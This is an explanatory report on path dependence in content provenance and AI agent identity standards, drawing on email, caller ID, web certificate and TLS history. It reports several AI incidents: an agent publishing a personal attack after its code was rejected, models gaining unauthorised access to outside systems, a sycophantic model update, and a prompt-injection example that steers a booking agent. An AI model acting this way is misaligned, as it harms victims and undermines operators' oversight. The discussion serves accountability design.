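# Path dependence in content provenance and agent identity standards

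## What must be known to hold someone accountable for an AI agent's act?

Content provenance standards are technical rules for recording where a picture, video, sound recording or text came from and what happened to it afterwards. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose signed records are publicly known as Content Credentials. Google's SynthID instead hides a signal in the content itself. Agent identity standards are newer and cover AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. Some of these standards cover how an agent proves what it is to a website it visits. Others cover how a person gives an agent limited authority, or how an agent shows a shop that it may spend someone's money.

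Companies are now adopting standards for content provenance and agent identity, and early technical choices in a standard can be hard to undo once cameras, browsers, files and contracts depend on them. Economists call this path dependence. It matters for accountability because if a standard has no place for some fact about an agent's act, a court that needs the fact years later will not find it in the record.

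### The travel firm

In an invented case, a small travel firm runs an AI agent that writes its hotel listings and handles customers' requests. The agent edits a photo that a hotel supplied, replacing the car park behind the building with a garden, and publishes it on the firm's website. A customer who likes the garden asks for a room with free cancellation for up to 300 euros. The firm's agent hands the booking to a separate booking company's agent, which buys a non-refundable room with the customer's card. The customer then learns about the car park, and the hotel refuses a refund.

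The travel firm is the operator of the first agent, meaning the organisation that runs it, and the booking company is the operator of the second. The customer is the principal for the purchase: the person on whose behalf the agents act. For the photo the travel firm is operator and principal at once. Any of them might bear some blame, and so might the developer of the AI model inside either agent. To sort this out, someone has to answer five questions:

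1. Which software acted?
2. Which running copy of it acted?
3. Who operated it?
4. Who authorised the act, and within what limits?
5. What did the agents do, and in what order?

A software fault can affect everyone who uses the software, so the customer may not be the only victim. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users, perhaps because several changes to the training had combined badly. If a similar fault produced the false garden, other firms have false photos too, and a platform that hosts them needs to know which listings to check. The software includes the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the code that connects the model to its tools. A court would want to separate these, because the travel firm may have told its agent to make every hotel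 look its best, and the model's developer had no part in that.

Naming the software does not identify the copy that misbehaved. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release share a model hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a single running copy an instance and treats it as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. Instances of the same software behave differently when their users give them different instructions, or when an attacker hijacks one of them. A platform that can tell them apart can block the bad one and leave the others running. The booking company may also want to use this distinction to show a court that an attacker had hijacked one copy and that the company's product was otherwise sound. How long an instance's identity should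 last is unsettled, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, leaves open whether it should be fixed or end with the task.

The operator's name matters most to the victim. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI agent is not a legal entity, so the victim needs a person or company to claim money from. The paper compares the missing link to a car's number plate, which connects the car to a driver through a registry. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes a case where this link was missing. Its author had rejected code that an AI agent offered to a widely used Python library, and the agent published a personal attack in return. The author did not know who ran the agent, and the operator eventually came forward, but anonymously.

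Suppose the customer has found both companies. The booking company can still say that it received a request for a room under 300 euros with no condition about cancellation. The condition was lost in the handover between the agents, and whoever dropped it probably owes the refund. A court therefore needs the customer's instruction, including its limits, and the version of those limits that each agent received. The order of events can also change who is liable. If the customer withdrew the request a minute before the second agent paid, the purchase was unauthorized, even though the original permission was real. If the firm's agent edited the photo only after the booking, the false garden did not mislead this customer.

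### When the victim cannot find the operator

Victims of real incidents have already faced the third of these questions. In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. A configuration mistake had given the tests an internet connection they were not supposed to have. The affected organisations learned who was responsible from Anthropic itself. When Anthropic published an earlier account in July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had managed to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

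A detailed log does not always show which model was behind an agent's act. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered in July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it reconstructed the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model had powered the attack. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the attack, including a pre-release system. OpenAI had been slow to see the connection. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

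The victim knew in great detail what had happened and in what order, but not which software had done it or who operated it. An identity standard would not necessarily have helped, because an intruder has no reason to present an ID and a service can require one only at the access points it controls. The incidents do show that, for now, a victim may depend on the operator to notice what happened and admit responsibility.

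### Signatures, certificates, trust lists and watermarks

Most schemes for answering the five questions use the same few tools. One is the digital signature, a value that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. If the travel firm signs its photo and someone later alters a single pixel, the check fails.

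The signature alone does not show whose key made it. A certificate provides that link through a signed statement by an issuer that a public key belongs to a named party or product. When a browser opens a secure website, for example, it relies on a certificate that ties the site's key to its domain name. The browser decides which issuers to believe by using a trust list, which is the list of issuers whose certificates a checking tool accepts. Whoever edits that list has a good deal of power, because if the travel firm buys its certificate from an issuer that is not on it, the checking tool treats the signer as unknown even though the signature is mathematically sound.

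An issuer in good standing may still be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite research that found the certified websites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones.

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself that a detector can read. It can remain in a photo after a website strips the attached data, including any signed record. But a person may be able to remove a watermark too, and a typical one indicates only that AI made the content, not which system.

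These tools mostly serve authentication, which is proof of who or what is making a request. Authorisation is the decision about what that party may do. The hotel's website can authenticate the second agent through a valid signature and a certificate naming the booking company, but that doesn't show whether the customer agreed to a non-refundable room. Authorisation can also exist without authentication, as when a shop accepts a gift card without knowing who is holding it. Some digital access tokens work the same way, so anyone who steals one can use it.

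### Records of content and records of action

The travel firm's agent made a photo and set off a purchase. A record of content can travel inside the file it describes, so anyone who downloads the photo can in principle check what tool produced it and what edits followed. The purchase leaves no such file, only entries in the logs of the travel firm, the booking company, the hotel and the card issuer, each in its own format. A record of action has to show which agent sent a request, to whom, when and under whose authority, and the injured party must be able to get access to it.

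Provenance standards supply the first kind of record. Chan and colleagues compare their proposed IDs with existing systems and describe a C2PA record as a verifiable claim about content, which can point to an agent's ID but is not itself an ID. They also find everyday records of action too coarse. A user account distinguishes between users but not between the software each one runs. An API token, the password-like string that lets a program use an online service, identifies a user or device only on that service. Signed web requests and delegation tokens are newer attempts to do better. In the travel case, the photo might have a flawless record and the purchase a poor one, but neither would show that the false photo led to the purchase.

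### The case for agent identifiers

Before the current standards took shape, researchers had already argued for identifying agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the company that runs the system for users). *IDs for AI Systems* developed the idea. Its proposed ID contains a unique string that refers to one instance, along with attributes, which are any useful facts about that instance, such as safety documentation, past incidents, or the IDs of agents that it created. The ID is modelled on an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find the maintenance history of that plane.

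In one of its scenarios, a user starts an agent that creates sub-agents with several different AI companies, and each sub-agent makes scam calls through a telephone service. The service stores every caller's ID with the call record. When victims complain, police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. The paper acknowledges that police might also find the user through internet addresses, with more time and effort, so the benefit of IDs here is speed. The scenario also depends on the telephone service requiring an ID, since a scammer could otherwise run the agents at home without one.

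A receiver can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it in transit, forged it in the author's name, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections and signatures protect against alteration and forgery. A copied ID is harder to deal with because it passes every check on the ID itself, so a further technique is needed to bind the ID to the particular output. Even then, the ID's author may have made a mistake. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents move large sums or contact people, and thought that services should stay open to agents without IDs.

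*Infrastructure for AI Agents* added identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. The name need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it when a court needs it, much as internet providers can share information about their users in a criminal investigation. This would give the customer in the travel case a defendant without publishing the name of everyone who uses an agent. It would also create a store of names that thieves and governments might want, and the paper warns that lost anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers. People who write the standards are also discussing this worry. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked again why anyone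 wants to identify agents and what it means for the people they act for.

No scheme for identifying AI agents is generally accepted. The Agent Identity Registry Protocol Community Group, hosted by W3C, the main standards body for the web, starts from the premise that there is no agreed way to check, before a transaction, what an agent is, who controls it and what it may do.

### Why an identifier does not explain an act

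The main objection is that all of this identifies an agent but doesn't show why it acted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call it a "category error" to assume that a correct cryptographic check implies correct behaviour. Their central example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If a page on the hotel's site contained a hidden line telling booking agents to choose the non-refundable rate, and the second agent obeyed, its certificate would still be valid, its signature fresh and its operator's name correct. The records would all point to the booking company, with no trace of whoever planted the line.

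An investigator needs much more than a name. Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. The logs ideally include the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. Public incident databases rarely hold such material, because reporting is voluntary and the material is sensitive. The written reasoning may also be misleading. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' behaviour to their belief that the systems they had entered were part of a simulation. In September, after closer study, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model had said it believed.

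The objection is right, but it only partly weakens the case for identifiers. Chan and colleagues had already warned that an ID should not be the only or the conclusive evidence in an investigation. Many disputes can also be settled without knowing why the agent acted as it did. If the customer asked for free cancellation and the agent bought a room without it, the customer has a strong claim to a refund whatever happened inside the agent. The reasons matter when the two companies and the model's developer dispute who ultimately pays, and when a platform wants to prevent a repeat. An investigator then needs the identifier to know whose logs to request, and the logs must still exist. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to retain this information and give it to investigators on request.

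## What is path dependence, and how can it be tested for?

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. It can lead to lock-in, where leaving a standard costs its users more than staying, even if a better one exists. For example, suppose a standard has no field for the instruction that a customer gave to an agent. Its maintainers could add one next year, but whether they do depends partly on how many systems already rely on the old version and who would pay to update them.

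Path dependence can be harmless. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else chooses it too. Something as small as a dog running into the road might decide which side wins, but the islanders are equally well off on either side.

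### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to argue that remote and accidental events can shape an economy. On early typewriters, the metal bars that struck the paper jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, which took over manufacture in 1873, more or less completed the QWERTY layout. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival designs soon avoided the jams altogether, and some had a layout that David considers more sensible. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rivals began to offer QWERTY as well.

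David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's keyboard from the beginning. It created three conditions for lock-in:

- Typewriters and typists had to match. Employers wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had.
- Each new QWERTY user made QWERTY more attractive to the next one. Railways have the same property, as the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out, because a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it.
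- Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply. The manufacturers therefore adapted to the typists.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to David, they showed that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also admitted that a single story could not show how much of the economy works this way.

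### A worked example of lock-in

Arthur gave the argument a mathematical form in the 1983 paper and in a better-known article of 1989. In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them are type R and naturally prefer A, the other half are type S and prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each person takes whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keeps it for good. Suppose that the two are worth the following number of points:

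| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + number of A users | 8 + number of B users |
| Type S | 8 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

If A is one user ahead, a type S newcomer still prefers B. If A is two ahead, the options are equal to type S, and the example assumes that the newcomer chooses their natural favourite, B. If A is three ahead, it is worth one point more than B even to type S. Both types then choose A, so its lead grows with every arrival and B never gets another user.

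The same six people, with the same tastes, can produce different outcomes depending on the order in which they arrive. If three type R people arrive before three type S people, all six choose A. If the type S people arrive first, all six choose B. If the types alternate, beginning with an R, each technology gets three users and either could still win.

Until someone gets three ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a coin on each toss. From a tie, each technology wins half the time. A's chance from a lead of one is the average of its chances from a tie and from a lead of two. Its chance from a lead of two is the average of its chances from a lead of one and a lead of three, where it is certain to win. The chances must therefore rise in equal steps:

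| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average number of further arrivals until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first person to arrive moves A's chance of winning from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, and lock-in occurs after nine arrivals on average. If undecided people choose at random instead, as in the online explanation *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, lock-in occurs sooner, after an average of between six and seven arrivals.

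Timing also matters when trying to influence the outcome. If the first arrival is type S, a payment of slightly more than 2 points would make that person choose A, doubling A's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. But if A is already 20 users behind, even a type R person gets 18 points more from B, so the same payment would not change their choice. Arthur concludes that a government with a clear favourite should support it at the outset, but warns that it can be hard to tell which technology will eventually be better.

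Lock-in happens here only because each user adds a point for the next one. Without that, type R would always choose A, type S would always choose B, and the market would split about evenly whatever the order. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the benefit of extra users runs out at some point. So the theory applies to some records of an agent's actions more than others. The travel firm in the invented case can choose almost any format for its private logs, because nobody else routinely has to read them. It has much less freedom with signed requests, which are useless as proof unless the hotel's website can check them.

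### Why users may fail to switch together

Adopters in Arthur's model never switch. In *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner (1986) considered what happens when a better standard appears after an installed base has formed. For a digital standard, the installed base is the devices, software, files and certificates that depend on it. If the transition has to be gradual, the first people to switch lose compatibility with everyone else, so they bear more than their share of the burden. Farrell and Saloner call the resulting reluctance to switch excess inertia.

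An extension of the worked example shows this. Suppose A has won and has 100 type R users, who each get 110 points from it. A new standard, C, is worth 50 points plus the number of its users. If everyone switched, each would get 150 points, but the first person to switch would get only 51. Thirty people would have to switch at an immediate loss before the next person gained by switching. Each would do better to wait for the others, so it might be that nobody switches.

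A gateway can solve this problem. It is a converter that lets users of two incompatible standards work together. With a perfect gateway between A and C, the first person to switch would still benefit from the other 99 users and get 150 points immediately.

Users can also switch too readily. People who move to a new standard may ignore the cost to those who cannot follow, such as the owners of cameras that cannot receive updates. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum. They also find that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, and that announcing a new product early can be critical to its success. The welfare effects of these tactics are ambiguous, so the fact that a standard is hard to displace doesn't show that anyone should try to displace it.

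### Was QWERTY really a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the claim that the market had chosen a bad keyboard in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and gave a shorter account in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). They searched for the Navy study in places including the Library of Congress and the National Archives before finding a copy at Dvorak International.

The Navy gave 14 typists 83 hours of training on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75 percent. A group of 18 typists who received more QWERTY training improved by only 28 percent. But the study compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group, which hid some of the QWERTY group's progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured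 improvement by almost half. They also found that Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's top expert on this kind of study during the war. Earle Strong, who later tested the keyboards for the US government, reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself.

In Strong's test in the 1950s, ten government typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then practised alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY typists improved faster. This is good evidence against retraining an office's staff, but weaker evidence about which layout would be better for a beginner, since there were only 20 typists and all of them had learned QWERTY first.

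Liebowitz and Margolis also challenge the idea that QWERTY had no serious competition. In 1889, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. Rival manufacturers could train typists too, and in the 1930s it cost only five dollars to change the keys on an old machine. If another layout had been much better, someone should have been able to make money from it.

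Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested claims about QWERTY's origins with probability theory and computer searches, and found strong support for David's and Arthur's arguments for path dependence. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 article by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who ran laboratory experiments to see whether markets get stuck with an inferior product. They found no examples and concluded that the problem is more a concern for theorists than for real markets. However, people in a laboratory have not spent years learning a skill that a switch would make worthless, so the experiments may understate the problem.

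Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about the Navy study, and without that study there is little reason to think QWERTY is much worse than Dvorak. QWERTY may still have won by chance. In the worked example, the order of arrival decides which technology takes the market, even though neither is better overall.

### When lock-in justifies intervention

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. First-degree path dependence does no harm, because the path people took is as good as any other. In second-degree path dependence, the outcome is worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Third-degree path dependence is an error that people could have avoided, or could still correct, at a cost lower than the benefit.

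They argue that only the third degree should worry policymakers. If nobody could have known better, there was no mistake to prevent. If moving everyone to the new standard would cost more than they would gain from it, staying with the old one is the right decision.

Liebowitz and Margolis also think third-degree cases are rare. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first user and B only 4, but B becomes better once it has many users. Each newcomer takes A, and the market locks in to the wrong technology. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if everybody knew these numbers, they would all choose B. If only one person knew them, that person could buy the rights to B, subsidise its early users and recover the money from later ones. They illustrate this with two sites that compete to attract 100 firms. The owner of the better site could profitably spend up to 2,090, while the owner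 of the other could spend only 1,450.

The history of video recorders supports them. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA then introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, and VHS was outselling Beta within months. Sony's early lead did not protect it against a product that suited buyers better.

But this remedy needs an owner who can collect the gains, and Arthur's model is explicitly about technologies that are open to all. Nobody can easily recover the cost of subsidising an open standard by charging its later users. Accountability standards have the further problem that many of the people who would benefit are not users. The customer in the travel case would gain from a better record of the booking, but the travel firm, the booking company and the hotel decide what to record, and they might all be content with a standard that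 leaves victims without evidence. Markets may therefore correct this kind of error less reliably than they correct a bad video format, although an error is still worth fixing only if the benefits exceed the costs.

### Path dependence in institutions

Standards also depend on committees, certificate issuers and sometimes laws. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, extended the theory to organisations and institutions. He argued that shared experience gives people consistent expectations, which let them coordinate without a central authority. He also argued that an organisation's information channels and codes resemble long-lasting equipment, because the organisation cannot function without them. The format of a log or a signed record is such a code.

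The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. Political rules bind everyone, so people cannot choose a rival set. Those in power can use their authority to entrench their position. It is often hard to tell whether a policy has failed, and the pressure to correct mistakes is weaker than in a competitive market. These are good reasons to ask who controls a standard. On the other hand, a committee can change a rule by voting, but could not have retrained every typist that way, so institutional control can make a standard either harder or easier to change.

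### A test for lock-in

These arguments suggest five things to ask about any early choice in a standard:

1. What depends on it?
2. Who can change it?
3. What would a change cost, and who would pay?
4. Is there a gateway?
5. Was a better option available at the time?

The first four show how firmly the choice is locked in, and the last shows whether the lock-in was an avoidable mistake. Typewriters, typists' skills and training courses all depended on the QWERTY layout. Any manufacturer could change its machines, but the main obstacle was the weeks of practice each typist would need. Employers had little reason to pay for a skill that typists could take to another job. Computers later provided a kind of gateway, and David mentions that the Apple IIc had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, but users still had to learn the new layout. Since there is no good evidence that a much better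 layout was available, QWERTY is locked in without being an obvious mistake.

The answers can change as more people adopt a standard, so each answer should be dated. A handful of companies may be able to change a draft at one meeting, but once the standard is as widespread as email, caller ID or web certificates, they may need the cooperation of people they have never met.

Gateways are less useful for accountability than for keyboards, because a gateway can translate a record into another format but cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded. If the booking company's system never stored the customer's condition about free cancellation, no later software can recover it from that system. A new version of the standard has the same limitation, because it helps only with acts that happen after people adopt it.

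The fifth question requires evidence that a better idea was workable, not only that someone had it. Researchers proposed identifiers for individual running copies of an agent in 2024, so the designers of later standards could have known about them. But Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with such identifiers at the time. Showing that leaving them out was an avoidable mistake would also require evidence that the designers could have made them work at a reasonable cost.

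## What do earlier standards show about repairing an early choice?

Email, telephone caller ID and web certificates all began with gaps in what they proved about the other party, which engineers have since tried to close while the systems stayed in use. The designers of the encryption protocol TLS had a different problem. They had planned for new versions, but installed equipment rejected them.

### Email without proof of the sender

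Engineers first standardised SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, in 1982, according to cylab.be's *Email (in)security*. Hutzler and colleagues write that internet mail lets people exchange messages without arranging it first or authenticating the sender. That was sensible on a small research network, and the openness is still useful because a hotel can get an enquiry from a stranger. But the sender's software can put anything in the "From" line, so a criminal can put the travel firm's address there and ask its customers for a deposit.

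The repair has three parts. All of them use DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names.

1. SPF (2006) lets the travel firm list the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks at the return address, which the reader normally doesn't see, and checks whether the sending server is on that domain's list.
2. DKIM (2007) adds a digital signature. The firm's server signs the body and some of the headers, and the firm publishes the public key in DNS. Portland State University's *Email Security* notes that this check, unlike SPF, survives forwarding, because the signature travels with the message.
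3. DMARC (2015) ties these checks to the "From" line. At least one of them must pass for a domain that matches the one the reader sees. The firm also publishes a policy asking receivers to do nothing about failures ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject").

DMARC is necessary because a criminal can pass SPF and DKIM with their own domain. They register the domain, list their own server and sign with their own key, then write the travel firm's address in the "From" line. The message fails DMARC because the criminal's domain is not the travel firm's.

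The current specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), deliberately excludes lookalike domains, false display names and proof of anything other than a domain. If the travel firm's agent emailed a customer a false promise, a DMARC pass would tie the message to the firm's domain but would not show which software wrote the message or who told it to.

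The repair also breaks some legitimate mail. A mailing list that adds a footer invalidates the DKIM signature, and the list's server is not on the original sender's SPF list. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) recounts that the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) began revising DMARC in earnest after 2019 and finished on 20 May 2026. The group still had no full solution to the mailing list problem. EmailLabs quotes the new text, which forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because the sender's policy is "reject".

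DMARC adoption has grown faster than enforcement. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records at 52.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains, up from 29.1% in 2023, but only 22.9% had a policy of quarantining or rejecting failures. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found a similar gap in a July 2026 scan of a million popular domains. Of the 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, 46.9% enforced it fully. Another 58,064 had published an identical starter record with no enforcement and no reporting. Adoption is lower among less popular domains. DMARCguard cites a count of 73.3 million domains in which only 14.9% had a record.

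Much of the recent growth came from pressure by the large mail providers. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced conditions for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these senders have needed SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record since February 2024, and the "From" domain must match the SPF or DKIM domain. Google planned to start rejecting non-compliant mail in April 2024 and tightened enforcement in November 2025. Yahoo backed the same changes, and Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* gives 5 May 2025 as the start of similar rules for Outlook.com.

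The rules led big senders to prove who they are much more often. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that, by Google's count, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. But both Google and Microsoft accept a DMARC policy of "none", and Berezin observes that a very large share of domains stopped there. The owners of most popular domains still don't ask receivers to block impostors.

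### Caller ID that the caller could set

Caller ID spread in the United States from the late 1980s. A business's switchboard could supply the number shown to the person being called, so a hotel with forty lines could show the front desk's number on every call. US rules still permit this. The risk was modest while few companies could connect such equipment, but internet telephony later let almost anyone choose a number cheaply, so scammers could appear to be calling from a bank.

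The repair is a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecommunications regulator, describes how they work. The phone company that puts a call on the network signs a small record containing the caller's number, the company's name and a rating from A to C, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call. The receiving company fetches the signer's certificate, checks the signature and can use the result when deciding whether to block or label the call.

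The rating, called an attestation, indicates how much the signing company knows about its customer. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of robocalls (unwanted automated calls) at each level. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, collects the data from hundreds of phone companies.

| Rating | What the signing company asserts | Robocalls among these calls, August 2026 |
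|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer, who has a right to use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether they have a right to the number | 3.8% |
| C | It only knows where the call entered its network | 7.8% |

So an A rating carries information, but it is a weak guarantee. Calls rated A are about four times as common as calls rated C, and on these figures roughly two in five rated robocalls carry an A. The ten signers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Each company rates its own paying customers, and one firm told the FCC that phone companies earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity.

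Coverage is also incomplete. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest figure TransNexus has recorded. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) put the figure at 38.0% less than a year earlier. Signatures work only on networks that use internet technology, and TransNexus suspects that many calls lose them on older equipment along the way. TNS (2025), which sells services to phone companies, found that 84% of calls between the largest US carriers were signed and verified in the first half of 2025. The Record's *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules* describes a later TNS finding that many smaller carriers still had not fully adopted the system.

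Signing phone calls has made some abuse harder. Congress required it in the TRACED Act of 2019, and the largest companies had to comply by mid-2021. Bercu (2025), who runs the industry group that traces illegal calls, told Congress that large-scale spoofing campaigns had declined. Investigators can also use the signature to identify which phone company to question. In November 2026 the FCC ordered every US provider to refuse traffic from eight companies that had ignored such enquiries (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026).

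The signature, however, identifies a phone company rather than the caller. If the travel firm's agent phoned the hotel, the hotel would need the phone company's customer records to find the firm. The reliability of those records depends on the company's checks. In April 2026, almost five years after signing became compulsory, the FCC asked for comments on which identity details companies should have to collect and keep.

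### Web certificates from any listed issuer

Browsers have shipped with lists of trusted certificate issuers since the mid-1990s, and any issuer on a browser's list could certify any website. Website owners could buy from any listed issuer, and browser makers did not have to track which issuer served which site. But an attacker needed to break into only one issuer, and could choose the weakest.

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. One was valid for every Google site, and someone used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it did not tell the public. The attack became public in late August, after Chrome warned a Gmail user in Iran that something was wrong.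 Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government, whose websites relied on DigiNotar, had to replace its certificates in a hurry.

Google engineers responded by publishing Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs, in 2013. An issuer submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp. The browser refuses a certificate without enough timestamps. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered.

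The log's operator must not be able to delete an embarrassing entry. To prevent this, the log computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each certificate, then hashes those fingerprints together in pairs, repeating until a single value represents the whole log. Changing any old entry would change that value, so anyone who kept yesterday's value can ask for a short proof that today's log still contains every entry from yesterday.

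Chrome required timestamps from public logs for all certificates issued after April 2018, seven years after the DigiNotar failure. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox on desktop computers in 2025. Even before these requirements, the logs revealed in 2015 that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's domains without permission. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the valid certificates on the web, so removing it within days would have broken a large part of the web. Chrome therefore withdrew its trust in stages, ending in October 2018.

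Timestamps have since made removing a certificate issuer less disruptive. When Google lost confidence in the issuer Entrust in 2024, Chrome used them to refuse certificates logged after a date in November but kept accepting older ones until they expired, so Entrust's customers could wait until their next renewal to switch issuers.

The original choice is still in place, since any listed issuer can create a certificate for any site. A site owner can name its permitted issuers in DNS, and issuers have had to respect this since 2017, but a careless or hacked issuer might not. Because of the repair, a false certificate must now appear in public before the main browsers will accept it.

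### A version number that nobody could raise

TLS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website. In its original design, the browser's first message gave the highest version it supported, and a server that knew only an older version replied with the older one. This let browsers and servers upgrade independently. But new versions were rare, and none came out for ten years after TLS 1.2 in 2008. Meanwhile, companies sold servers and firewalls that dropped any connection with an unfamiliar version number. Their customers had no reason to notice, because no browser was sending one yet.

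The fault appeared when browser makers began to test TLS 1.3. In early 2017 Google switched on a draft version in Chrome but soon switched it off because web-filtering equipment had cut off schools' Chromebooks. The IETF's working group eventually made the new protocol look like TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 browser puts the TLS 1.2 version number in the old version field and the true version in an extension that older servers ignore. The rest of the opening exchange imitates a browser resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session, and even includes a message that is there only because some equipment requires it.

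The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, after about four years of work, and by mid-2025 roughly three quarters of the popular sites in Qualys's SSL Pulse survey supported it. The repair worked, but it required abandoning the old version field, which will now always read "1.2".

Designers often leave room in a protocol for later additions, such as a version number or a list of optional fields. In RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (2021), Thomson and Pauly argue that these extension points remain usable only if people use them, because otherwise products that mishandle them spread unnoticed. In TLS, for instance, a browser can state what type of name it is using for a server. Only one type ever came into use, and so much software assumes it that adding another is no longer practical.

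By contrast, developers regularly add new header fields to email, web traffic and telephone signalling, so software is written to ignore fields it does not recognise. This helps explain how engineers could add DKIM signatures to email and signed records to phone calls without breaking older systems.

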